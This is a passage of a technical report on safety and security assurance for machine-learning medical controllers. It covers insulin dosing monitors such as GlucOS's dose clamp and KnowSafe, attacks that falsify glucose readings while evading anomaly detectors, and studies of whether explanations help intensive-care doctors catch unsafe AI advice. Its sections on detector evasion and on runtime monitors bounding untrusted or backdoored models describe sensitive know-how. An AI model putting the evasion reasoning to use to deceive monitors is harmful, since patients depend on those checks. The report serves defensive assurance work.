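false alarms a day, or about three. A sensor that reports every minute, like the one on the rig, would cause about 14. If the errors were independent, someone who slept for eight hours with the five-minute sensor would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm each night. To reduce false alarms to one a month, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.012% of readings.

Almost all the alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose one of 10,000 users is attacked for two hours on a given day. The attacker alters 24 readings, and a detector with a recall of 0.71 flags 17 of them. On the same day, the detector flags about 28,800 genuine readings, so only about one alarm in 1,700 is correct. The attack rate is invented, but a lower rate would make the proportion of correct alarms even smaller. Users would soon learn to ignore the alarms, including the correct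 ones.

The detector could wait for three suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm. If its errors were independent, a 1% false-positive rate would then cause a false alarm only about once every nine years. But errors are likely to cluster, since an unusual meal or hard exercise affects many readings, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also gives the attacker more time, and with a recall of 0.71 for each reading, the detector has only about a 36% chance of flagging all of the first three altered readings.

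Neither study from the group reports false alarms per day, and their settings were not meant for a product. In *ROAST*, four of the five detectors use a threshold that classifies half of their training data as abnormal. This suits the new method, whose training data are half genuine and half altered. The researchers used the same threshold for detectors trained only on genuine data to make the comparison fair. Such a detector would flag about 144 genuine readings a day if the readings were similar to its training data.

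MAD-GAN appears far better, with a precision of 0.9996 in one set of tests. This does not establish a low false-alarm rate, because precision depends partly on the share of altered data in the test. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall and a precision equal to that share. Before relying on a detector like MAD-GAN, a manufacturer should run it on several weeks of genuine readings from each kind of patient and count the alerts.

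The safety team must also decide what happens after an alert. *Learning from the Good Ones* treats false alarms as less serious than missed attacks, which is reasonable when a patient approves each dose and can repeat the measurement. In a closed loop, an alert might pause insulin delivery. Three false alarms a day, each causing a 30-minute pause, would stop insulin for 90 minutes. An attacker who could not cause an overdose might instead trigger alarms to stop delivery. Returning to the patient's usual background rate would be safer than stopping insulin, but would lose some of the benefit of automation.

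### Attackers who know about the detector

*ROAST* states that none of its attackers knew about the detector. Even those with full knowledge of the forecasting network chose readings only for their effect on the forecast. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who also tried to make the readings look normal could reduce recall, especially for neural-network detectors. *Learning from the Good Ones* also uses an attack designed to mislead the forecaster, not to evade a particular detector. The published recall figures therefore measure detection of attackers who do not know about the detector or who ignore it.

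*Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes attacks on the detector itself, in this case trained safety monitors for an artificial pancreas. In some tests the attacker had full access to the monitor. In others the attacker had only its inputs and outputs and had to rely on a substitute. The attacks made small changes chosen to increase the monitor's error, but not to maximize the insulin dose as well. A serious attacker would try to do both, so the tests do not show how much harm an attacker could do while staying hidden.

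Research on industrial control systems suggests that an attacker could falsify glucose readings without being detected. Many detectors in those systems compare each reading with a forecast and raise an alarm when the difference is unusually large. The 2018 paper on false data injection describes altered data whose differences from the forecast had the same statistical distribution as those of genuine data, so the detector was no more likely to raise an alarm. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) likewise assumes an attacker who knows the detector's settings and keeps alarms at their normal rate. Glucose is harder to predict than many industrial processes, which makes it harder for an attacker to imitate normal behaviour exactly but also forces the defender to tolerate larger differences from the forecast.

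Reducing false alarms lets the attacker falsify readings even more without being detected. Suppose the difference between reading and forecast follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. A threshold of 26 mg/dL would wrongly flag about 1% of genuine readings. Limiting false alarms to one a month would require a threshold of about 39 mg/dL, which would let the attacker falsify each reading by up to 50% more without an alarm. The total error could grow much larger than either threshold, because each new forecast would start from readings that were already false.

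A safety argument must establish how large that total error can become. If a controller aims for 110 mg/dL and its readings are always 25 mg/dL too high, it will tend to bring the displayed value to 110, which leaves the patient at about 85. With a steady error of more than 40 mg/dL, the patient would settle below 70, in the hypoglycaemic range. For this controller, the safety team could therefore ask the security team to show that nobody can keep the readings more than 40 mg/dL too high without detection. The real limit should be lower, because meals and exercise will sometimes take glucose below its average.

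The same limit would apply to a faulty sensor, so one requirement could serve both the safety and security halves of the assurance case, though the evidence for each would differ. Service records and laboratory comparisons could show how often sensors drift past the limit by accident. For attacks, the manufacturer could give hired testers full details of the detector and measure the largest error they can maintain without triggering an alarm. If that error exceeds the limit, the controller needs protection that still works when the reading is wrong.

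## Limiting the dose when the model cannot be trusted

A limit on the dose reduces the harm from a bad decision even if nobody detects the fault or attack that caused it. GlucOS, an insulin system from the University of California, Davis, relies on such a limit. It lets users choose any predictive model and is meant to keep them safe even if that model is malicious. The limit depends on correct glucose readings, so it does not protect against the false readings described in the previous section.

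The dose limit is enforced by a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the controller's inputs or outputs during use and can override it. Engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simple one they trust more, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. For insulin, it is hard to decide how far the complex controller may depart from the simple one, because too tight a limit removes the benefit of the complex controller and too loose a limit allows it to cause severe hypoglycaemia.

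### An insulin allowance for the network

*GlucOS* argues that all correct dosing algorithms give the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, because the total depends mainly on what the person eats. They differ in timing. A network that predicts a meal can give insulin before glucose rises, while a reactive controller waits until the sensor shows the rise. GlucOS therefore lets the network give insulin early, up to the amount of background insulin the person needs in three hours.

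Each new sensor reading starts the same process:

1. The core program, called the BioKernel, sends recent readings and doses to the network and to a simple, reactive PID controller.
2. Each proposes a delivery rate for the next 30 minutes.
3. The BioKernel adds up the difference between the network's doses and the PID controller's over the past three hours.
4. If the network is within its allowance, the pump follows it. Otherwise, the BioKernel clamps the network's dose, which means cutting it back to the limit.

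There is also a limit on how much less insulin the network can give. The network runs outside the BioKernel, so a user can replace it without touching the 25 lines of code that limit it. The dose calculation in OpenAPS, the open-source controller used in the bench attack, takes 1,192 lines and has 63 inputs and settings.

As an illustration, take an adult who needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour and whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each extra unit. The allowance is 3 units. A malicious network asks for 10 units an hour while the reactive controller asks for 1, so every five minutes it gives an extra

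(10 − 1) / 12 = 0.75 units

The controller uses up the allowance in 20 minutes. Without the clamp, it would give 27 extra units in three hours, which could be fatal if untreated.

The 3 extra units could still lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. But the reactive controller accounts for insulin that has not yet acted, so it should now withhold the background dose. After three hours, it will have withheld about 3 units, cancelling the excess. The network can then give more insulin as its old doses drop out of the three-hour window. If the reactive controller still gives nothing, the wearer receives about 3 units every three hours, the same as the normal background total.

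Timing still matters because insulin acts slowly. Suppose that after two hours, 1.5 of the extra units have acted, but withholding the background dose has removed the effect of only 0.5 units. The net effect is one extra unit, or a fall of 50 mg/dL. Someone who started at 120 mg/dL would be at 70, and someone who started at 100 would be at 50, well into the hypoglycaemic range. The 2024 version of *GlucOS* accepts that a wrong prediction might still lead to low glucose.

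### A tenfold overdose in 21 virtual patients

The researchers tested the clamp on 21 virtual patients in Simglucose, the simulator that also supplied the data for the glucose network's safety case. With the unaltered network and no clamp, average time in range was 88.44%. When the researchers multiplied the network's doses by ten, it fell to 0%, and the patients' glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL the whole time. Adding the clamp raised time in range to 78.22%. When the network gave only a tenth of the required insulin, the clamp again kept time in range above 70%, the minimum that the American Diabetes Association recommends.

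These figures don't establish how safe the clamped patients were. With 78.22% of their time in range, they were still out of range for more than five hours a day, and the paper does not report how much of that time was below 70 mg/dL. This matters because five hours at 45 mg/dL could be fatal, while the same time at 190 mg/dL would do little immediate harm. The 2024 version sets a goal of less than 4% of time in hypoglycaemia, so a reviewer would need the percentage of time in hypoglycaemia for the clamped runs.

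The clamp also restricts an honest network:

| Virtual patients | Honest network, no clamp | Honest network with clamp | Reactive controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.44% | 86.84% | 82.48% |
| Children | 86.6% | 85.42% | 77.31% |
| Adolescents | 85.23% | 82.38% | 81.98% |
| Adults | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88.25% |

The clamp reduced time in range by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or about 23 minutes a day. For adults and children, the network kept most of its advantage over the reactive controller. For adolescents, it kept only 0.4 points of its 3.25-point advantage. A manufacturer might want to give adolescents a larger allowance, but would have to accept a larger possible overdose.

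### Checking the pump and the body

The clamp limits the dose the BioKernel requests, but another program, the pump driver, translates the request into messages for the pump. The driver is about 14,500 lines long, nearly three times the size of the BioKernel. If it sent a command for 3 units twice, by mistake or because someone had tampered with it, the wearer would receive 6 units.

GlucOS places a small checker between the driver and the pump. The BioKernel sends the checker each command it issues, and the checker compares these commands with the driver's messages. If the driver adds, changes or drops an insulin command, the checker rejects further commands and switches the system to manual dosing. If the driver drops a command to cancel a dose, the checker first sends the cancellation itself, since nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it.

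To test the checker, the researchers attached a pump to a stuffed animal and modified a driver to add, drop and change commands. The checker caught every manipulation. It also raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

The wearer's body can also make a correct dose dangerous. Exercise can make someone much more sensitive to insulin, and a pump tube that has entered a vein delivers insulin straight into the blood. GlucOS looks for such changes with what it calls the biological invariant, a condition that should hold as long as its picture of the body is accurate:

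expected change in glucose − observed change ≤ 30 mg/dL

If GlucOS predicts that glucose will fall by 10 mg/dL and it falls by 45, the difference is −10 − (−45) = 35 mg/dL, so GlucOS stops insulin delivery. Delivery resumes if the difference returns to normal within two hours. Otherwise, GlucOS alerts the wearer and switches to manual dosing. The 2024 version also raises the glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL when the difference is smaller.

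The 2024 version of the paper defines the threshold as 30 mg/dL per hour, and the 2025 version defines it as 30 mg/dL in 30 minutes, which lets glucose depart from the forecast twice as fast. Both versions report the same 90 days of data from one user, so it is unclear which threshold produced the results. Violations occurred 9% of the time. Forty-nine of them lasted at least half an hour, and the longest lasted 65 minutes. The researchers examined the five that occurred in one week, and exercise had caused them all.

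Sensor error makes the threshold hard to set. The researchers assume readings are within 10% of the true value. If the sensor reads 150 mg/dL at both ends of the window, true glucose could have fallen from about 167 to 136, a drop slightly larger than the threshold. A check that allowed for this worst case would sometimes stop insulin unnecessarily, but one that ignored it could miss a real fall.

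The invariant also does not protect against false high readings. GlucOS takes no action when glucose falls less than expected, because a meal would have the same effect. An attacker who kept the readings high while insulin lowered the wearer's true glucose would produce that pattern.

### Proving the code around the network

The researchers proved properties of the most critical code with Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in prover. The programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and the prover checks the code against those conditions for every permitted input. For example, the pump must wait at least 4.2 minutes between certain automatic doses, and the background rate must drop to zero if current or predicted glucose is at or below a set threshold.

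The researchers checked 31 conditions across eight functions and found nine bugs. Seven could have produced insulin commands with invalid values, such as a negative dose or a delivery that ended before it began. The bugs were all in supporting code that a team might have considered too minor to verify, such as the user settings, and not in the core dosing algorithms.

These proofs do not depend on the network's learned values, so unlike proofs about the network itself, they remain valid after retraining. But they cover a Dafny copy of the code, which the researchers translated by hand, line by line, from the Swift program that runs on the phone. The researchers tested both versions for differences, but this does not guarantee that the two always behave the same way.

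The proof of the clamp also assumes that its limits suit the user. If someone entered the background rate in the example as 2 units an hour instead of 1, the allowance would be 6 units. The clamp would still behave as the researchers had proved, but it would permit an overdose twice as large.

### Warning the wearer

GlucOS also predicts low glucose and warns the wearer, who can eat sugar to prevent it. The program fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it by 15 minutes. If glucose is 95 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the line reaches 65 and the phone sounds an alert.

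Six students with type 1 diabetes used the alerts for two months alongside their sensors' usual alarms. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or by about 16 minutes a day, and all six improved. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the students may have paid more attention to their glucose because they were taking part. Nobody attacked their devices, so the study is only indirect evidence that alerts would help during an attack.

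Five of the six students changed the alert settings, and the researchers concluded that users needed this control to avoid alert fatigue. The students said that knowing how the forecast worked helped them trust it. CITRIS's *Seed Award project transforms glucose monitoring with AI* attributes similar alerts from the same group to machine learning, but the alerts in GlucOS use only simple linear regression.

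The alerts originally came from a separate app that received its data through the cloud. One participant lost the internet connection while canoeing and could not get alerts, so the researchers moved them into the BioKernel. This added code to the part of the system that everyone has to trust, but made the alerts more reliable. They still help only if the readings are correct and the wearer is awake and able to respond.

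### One person on full insulin delivery

Six of the seven people who have used GlucOS were students, and they used only its alerts. The seventh, whom the researchers call Bob, has used it to deliver insulin since November 2023. Sam King, one of the researchers, told UC Davis Health (2025) that he is Bob.

In the one reported week of neural-network dosing, Bob's glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% under the reactive controller. His time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. These differences are small enough that an ordinary change in his meals or exercise could explain them, but the week shows that the parts can work together on a phone with a real sensor and pump.

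The monitor also intervenes when the network is uncompromised. The network and the reactive controller gave the same command 33.0% of the time. Their commands differed the rest of the time, and the pump followed the network 39.9% of the total time and the reactive controller 27.1%. The researchers consider this a suitable balance, but it means the wearer's treatment depends heavily on the reactive controller even when nobody is attacking.

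By July 2025, Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model similar to OpenAPS, so his long experience with GlucOS is mostly useful as evidence about the surrounding system. He was also unusually well supported. He had weekly safety meetings with the research team, saw his endocrinologist every three months instead of once a year, and helped design the system.

### Where the clamp could fail

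The clamp's most important assumption is that the sensor and pump hardware are free of attacks. If a sensor shows 230 mg/dL when true glucose is 80 mg/dL, the network and the reactive controller will both command more insulin. Their doses may differ too little for the clamp to reduce the dose.

An attacker might be able to cause a bad dose without tampering with the sensor. The 2024 version describes someone who serves the wearer food with carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate, so that genuine readings lead the network to a bad dose. The clamp would limit this attack because the reactive controller still receives accurate readings.

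The simulated attacks were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that subtler ones are possible. A subtle attack cannot exceed the allowance, but it could use it at a worse moment. A network that always gives ten times too much insulin uses up its 3 units as soon as they are available, whereas a subtler one could dose normally all day and deliver them when the wearer goes to bed at 90 mg/dL. A stronger test would search for the most harmful sequence of doses that the clamp permits, then report the lowest glucose for each virtual patient.

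The reactive controller also depends on an accurate estimate of the wearer's insulin sensitivity. Suppose exercise doubles the example adult's sensitivity to 100 mg/dL per unit. The same 3 units could then lower glucose by 300 mg/dL instead of 150. The biological invariant is meant to detect this change, but only after glucose has begun to fall too fast, when much of the insulin may already be in the body. The researchers could not test this combination because their simulator does not support such changes in physiology.

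### Predicting and correcting hazards with KnowSafe

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, take a different approach. Their safety engine sits between the controller and the pump, predicts where glucose is heading and replaces the controller's doses if it expects a hazard. It works in three stages:

- Two neural networks forecast glucose, one over 30 minutes and the other over two hours. If a forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the time until it does so becomes the deadline for correcting the problem.
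- A path-planning algorithm from robotics looks for a route back to the target range before the deadline. It rejects routes that the body could not follow, for example those where glucose falls by more than 5 mg/dL in five minutes.
- Another neural network turns the route into a series of insulin doses.

The researchers used STPA, the safety method behind STPA-Sec, to derive ten safety rules. During training, the dosing network is penalized for breaking a rule. The penalty makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, whereas the clamp in GlucOS checks every command.

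Zhou and colleagues simulated faults and attacks on two controllers, using 20 virtual patients. They changed the controllers' glucose values or insulin outputs, or froze them, for limited periods. Of the 17,640 simulations, 6,545 led to high or low glucose without protection. The researchers repeated these with KnowSafe and five alternatives:

| Safety engine | Hazards prevented | Glucose above 180 mg/dL | Glucose below 70 mg/dL |
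|---|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Same hazard forecasts, but one network chooses each dose | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| One network that replaces the controller when they disagree | 85.4% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Similar networks and planner without the safety rules | 52.7% | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| Fixed safety rules | 50.9% | 27.4% | 21.7% |
| Equations that predict glucose one step ahead | 21.1% | 22.6% | 56.3% |

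The paper's summary compares KnowSafe with the two methods that prevented about half of the hazards. The closest alternative came within 4.3 percentage points of KnowSafe's prevention rate but let glucose go low about six times as often. KnowSafe also kept glucose above 54 mg/dL in every simulation, so its remaining failures were relatively mild.

KnowSafe intervened falsely in 5.4% of the 11,095 simulations that were not hazardous, and it caused no new hazards. Each simulation lasted 12.5 hours, so this would be about one false intervention every ten days. But the virtual patients had no meals or exercise during the test, and both would make glucose harder to predict. The network that scored 85.4% intervened falsely in 96.9% of the same simulations and created a new hazard in 21.3%.

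Like GlucOS, KnowSafe assumes its sensor readings are trustworthy. When the researchers attacked the sensor and rebuilt the missing values from earlier data, KnowSafe prevented 88.7% of hazards, and the share of simulations with low glucose rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. They also tested KnowSafe against an attacker who knew how it worked and paused the attack whenever it would have triggered an alarm. Glucose stayed in range in every simulation, but this attacker only paused attacks that the researchers had already designed and did not search for new ones.

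The test data also resembled the training data. The researchers trained separate networks for each virtual patient on three-quarters of that patient's simulations and tested them on the rest, which contained the same kinds of fault. They checked the glucose forecasts, but not the corrective doses, against recordings from real patients. The networks need retraining if a patient's physiology changes. A manufacturer would therefore need evidence about the monitor's own training data, because someone who poisoned that data could disable the protection.

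### Why one bound can support two claims

A proven dose bound can support both safety and security claims because it does not depend on why the network made a bad request. In the example, the claim would be that the network cannot cause the pump to deliver more than 3 units above the reactive controller's dose in any three hours. This holds whether the bad request comes from a programming error, poisoned training data, a backdoor or a bad forecast after an unusual meal. Nobody has to estimate how likely an attacker is to choose a particular output, because the proof covers every output.

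KnowSafe's 92.8% success rate cannot serve the same purpose, because it was measured on faults and attacks that the researchers chose, and a real attacker could concentrate on cases like the other 7.2%. It is still useful evidence about accidental faults if the simulated faults resemble those in real devices.

The safety and security teams would each have to support the bound with their own evidence. The safety team would need to show that 3 extra units are tolerable for the intended patients, including during exercise and sleep. The security team would need to show that an attacker cannot change the clamp, the background rate or the record of past doses. If an attacker could erase that record every 20 minutes, the network would get a fresh allowance each time.

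### When stopping insulin causes harm

The wearer needs background insulin even when the model cannot be trusted, so stopping delivery is not always safe. For the example adult, a two-hour stop leaves out 2 units, which could eventually raise glucose by 100 mg/dL. That rise would help if glucose started at 60 mg/dL but would be harmful at 250 mg/dL. Eight hours without insulin overnight could lead to ketoacidosis.

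The 2024 version of *GlucOS* warns that stopping insulin can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is still active. One of KnowSafe's ten rules forbids stopping insulin in that situation. GlucOS's manual mode also keeps delivering the minimum insulin the wearer needs. If sensor readings stop, GlucOS switches from the network to the reactive controller, which can fill in missing values for about 30 minutes. After that, the system changes to manual mode.

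The biological invariant is riskier because it turns insulin off completely. Bob's data violated the invariant 9% of the time, or roughly two hours a day. Turning insulin off was probably appropriate during exercise, when he needed less of it. But an attacker who could make the readings appear to fall too fast could also turn it off when glucose was high.

A safety case therefore needs a lower limit on insulin as well as an upper one. For the example adult, it might require that automatic stops never withhold more than 2 units overnight unless an alarm has woken the wearer. The security team would then have to test whether an attacker could get around this limit by triggering many stops, each too brief to set off the alarm.

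## Explaining an opaque controller to clinicians in sepsis and ventilation

In intensive care, a doctor can protect a patient by rejecting a model's bad recommendation, but only if the doctor recognises that it is bad. Developers often offer explanations to help with this, such as a chart of the measurements that most influenced the recommendation. An assurance case that relies on such a chart needs evidence that the chart describes the model correctly and that doctors make safer decisions with it.

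### A sepsis adviser that changed doses too abruptly

Doctors treat severe sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, Jia (2021) adapted a published reinforcement-learning model that recommends doses of both. The model learned from a large public database of intensive care records. It gained 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for better organ function and lower lactate, a substance that builds up when organs receive too little blood. These rewards did not directly discourage abrupt changes in dose.

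Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers looked for hazards in the planned treatment process. They used SHARD, a method that applies prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to each step. One of the six hazards they found was a sudden change in vasopressor dose. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a dose change takes effect quickly. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

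Every four hours, the model could choose either no vasopressor or one of four dose bands. The bands had medians from 0.04 to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Jia treated a change of more than 0.75 between consecutive doses as hazardous and counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had at least one such change.

| Source of the doses | Patients with a hazardous change | Estimated reward |
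|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded decisions | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Redesigned model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

The redesign had two parts. Jia gave the model a new input, the change relative to the previous dose, and added a penalty during training that grew with

max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The redesign reduced the number of patients with a hazardous change by 77.5%, but it also removed about three-quarters of the model's estimated advantage over the clinicians. The model's estimated reward fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians. Jia estimated these rewards with a simplified model of how patients respond, fitted to past records. No patient received treatment from either version, so the rewards are not evidence about survival.

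The safety requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice". Jia considers that the redesigned model meets it, but the model's 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' 3%, and the requirement did not set a number in advance. The threshold of 0.75 also excludes jumps that are almost as large. If each band is represented by its median, only a jump between no drug and the highest band exceeds the threshold. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so neither the count nor the penalty would include it. Jia reports that the changes became more reasonable overall, but a safety case should also give the figures for these slightly smaller jumps.

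A fixed limit on each change, like the clamp in GlucOS, would stop every such recommendation. It could also block a necessary change. The clinicians made changes this large in 60 patients, perhaps sometimes for good reason.

To explain the redesigned model, Jia trained a simpler one, a random forest, to imitate it. Jia then shuffled the values of one input at a time to measure how much the forest relied on each. A score for organ failure mattered most, and blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked highly, which makes clinical sense. The safety case presents this as a barrier against sudden dose changes, because the ranking should help the doctor make an informed final decision.

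The ranking is weak evidence for that claim. The random forest predicted only whether the model would recommend any vasopressor, so the ranking contains no information about a jump from a low dose to a high one. The ranking also describes the average over all patients, so it cannot explain the advice for the patient the doctor is treating. The count of hazardous changes is much better evidence, and it requires no explanation of the model.

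*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies safety engineering to the AI Clinician, the sepsis adviser introduced at the start of this report. It also begins with hazards, defining four in sepsis treatment.

### Three ways to explain a ventilator model

A ventilator breathes for a patient through a tube in the windpipe. Removing the tube too late can injure the airway or lead to pneumonia. If doctors remove it too early, they may have to put it back, which happens to up to a quarter of patients. Jia trained a neural network to predict each hour whether a patient would be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour. The network used 25 inputs and records from 2,299 patients. Jia explained the network in three ways.

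The first explanation identified influential training records. Jia trained one version of the network with patients whose tubes had to go back within 48 hours and another without them. For one test patient, only the version that included them wrongly predicted readiness. Jia then estimated how giving a training record z slightly more weight would change the error on that test patient t:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

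Here L is the error that training tries to reduce, ∇L is the direction of change in the network's internal values that increases L fastest, and H describes how the total error curves around the trained values. A positive result means the record made the prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients whose breathing tubes had been reinserted, so Jia excluded this group.

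The exclusion is understandable, because those records labelled patients as ready when they may not have been. But Jia investigated only one test patient this way, and removed the group before dividing the data into training and test sets. None of the 231 test patients had a failed tube removal, so the network's 86% accuracy provides no evidence about the patients most relevant to the hazard of removing a tube too soon.

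The second explanation used DeepLIFT, which compares a patient's inputs with reference values and divides the resulting difference in the prediction among the inputs. On average, the most important inputs were sedation level, oxygen concentration, ventilator mode and two airway pressures. These fit clinical expectations, while age, gender and ethnicity had little influence.

DeepLIFT can also explain the prediction for one patient, but its scores are easy to misread. Jia used the lowest value of each input as the reference, so any input at its minimum scores zero. One patient was taking no breaths of her own, so her spontaneous breathing rate scored zero. A clinician could conclude that this important fact had not affected the prediction, when the score only meant that the value matched the reference.

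The third method produces counterfactuals, altered versions of a patient's data that change the prediction. The same patient, a 78-year-old woman, scored 0.93, and any score above 0.5 meant staying on the ventilator. Jia generated four counterfactuals that scored between 0.17 and 0.46. Each changed at least five inputs. Jia takes this as a sign that no single input can reverse the advice for this patient, but acknowledges that one patient is not enough to establish robustness.

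Even for her, four examples cannot rule out a single change that the search missed. The counterfactuals also included unnecessary changes. When Jia restored the original arterial oxygen value in one of them, the score moved only from 0.168 to 0.169. A direct test would vary each input separately across its full range.

Jia suggests that counterfactuals could also help clinicians choose what to do next. This could be misleading because all four counterfactuals changed the ventilator mode, which clinicians set themselves. Clinicians may choose a gentler mode because they already think the patient is improving, and the network could learn that association. Changing the mode could make the network predict readiness without any improvement in the patient's lungs. The thesis presents this use only as a possibility, since nobody had used the network in patient care.

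### Developers, assessors and clinicians

The same chart could be useful to a developer but dangerous for a clinician to use at the bedside, because they have different ways of finding errors in it.

| User | Decision | Useful explanation | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix, or which data to use | Training records that contributed to an error | The corrected model does better on separate test cases |
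| Assessor | Whether to accept a safety claim | Inputs that matter most across many patients | The explanation matches the model, including in hazardous cases |
| Clinician | Whether to follow this advice now | Reasons for this patient's recommendation | Clinicians reject more unsafe advice with it than without it |

A developer can test an explanation by retraining the model, and an assessor has time to ask for more evidence, but a doctor with a deteriorating patient may have to decide within minutes.

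Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable GSN argument for deciding whether an explanation suits its purpose. The top goal is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. It has three supporting claims:

- **Right method:** the method gives the kind of explanation the user needs and is faithful enough to how the model works.
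- **Right context:** the explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** the audience can understand the explanation in the form in which it appears.

If a sepsis model recommends raising a vasopressor from 0.04 to 0.27, the explanation should account for the size of that increase for that patient. It should appear with the recommendation, before anyone adjusts the pump, and reach the nurse as well as the doctor, since nurses usually make the adjustments. "Mean blood pressure fell from 68 to 55 in the past hour" would be more useful than a list of numerical weights.

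Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a published system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and the second uses the map to make a diagnosis. Neither network is understandable on its own, but clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. The map is often better than an explanation added afterwards, because the second network actually uses it. However, it does not explain why the second network reached its diagnosis.

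Ward and Habli's pattern is a helpful checklist, though they leave its evaluation by practitioners to future work. It covers whether an explanation is faithful, relevant and satisfying, but it does not require evidence that people make better decisions with the explanation, and that evidence matters most for a clinician who must catch unsafe advice.

### Do explanations help doctors catch unsafe advice?

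Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. For each case, the doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple chart of the most important inputs. Fluid doses differed from those of doctors who saw no advice by an average of 90 ml an hour with the AI recommendation alone and 85 ml an hour when the chart was added. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the chart.

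The recommendations therefore influenced the doctors, but the explanations did not noticeably increase that influence. Some doctors said the factors in the charts seemed physiologically implausible. The experiment did not test whether explanations help doctors reject dangerous advice, which would sometimes mean reducing the recommendations' influence.

A later experiment did include dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, choosing doses before and after seeing what they believed was AI advice. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it deliberately unsafe for two of the patients. They then asked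 whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, which includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose themselves. If we count only the doses doctors stopped themselves, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The nurse's scripted attempts to change the doctors' minds succeeded 5% of the time.

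This is encouraging evidence for human review, though the errors were easier to spot than many real ones would be. Festor and colleagues used extreme overdoses and underdoses, and acknowledge that this could overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A safety case could cite the 83% figure for gross errors, but not as the probability of catching an attack, because an attacker could choose a smaller error.

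The experiment also cannot show that explanations helped, because every recommendation came with four of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined where 19 of the same doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, but with so few doctors this difference is too uncertain to interpret.

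A more basic problem with the design was that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not reflect what had gone wrong with an unsafe dose. They might still have helped a doctor who noticed that the reasons did not fit the recommendation. But the result is weak evidence about explanations that come from the model and change with its advice.

A fairer test would show doctors the same unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Even if every case were independent, it would need about 370 unsafe cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 83% to 90%. At two unsafe cases per doctor, that is about 185 doctors per group.

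Asking doctors whether they like the explanations is not a substitute for observing how they use them. In the 2023 experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. In the simulated ward, ratings were unrelated to how often doctors looked at the explanations.

Studies of other treatments also give little reason to rely on explanations. According to CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice about antibiotics, and rarely used the explanations. But they were significantly more likely to follow advice against switching a patient from intravenous to oral antibiotics, which seemed the more cautious choice, so errors that look cautious may be harder to catch. For example, an insulin adviser's recommendation to withhold a dose could look cautious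 but lead to ketoacidosis.

Human review can also fail. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, explanations did not prevent doctors from being misled by intentionally poor recommendations about psychiatric medication. A newer study of primary care doctors and lay people judging skin lesions, reported by Digital Health Insights, suggests that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

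In Jia's sepsis workflow, the doctor records a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes a final decision. This safeguard does not depend on explanations. A hospital could compare the doctor's first and final decisions and count how often the advice changed a good decision into a bad one. The extra step takes time at every dose, but it would provide evidence about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary information.

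### When an explanation does not match the model

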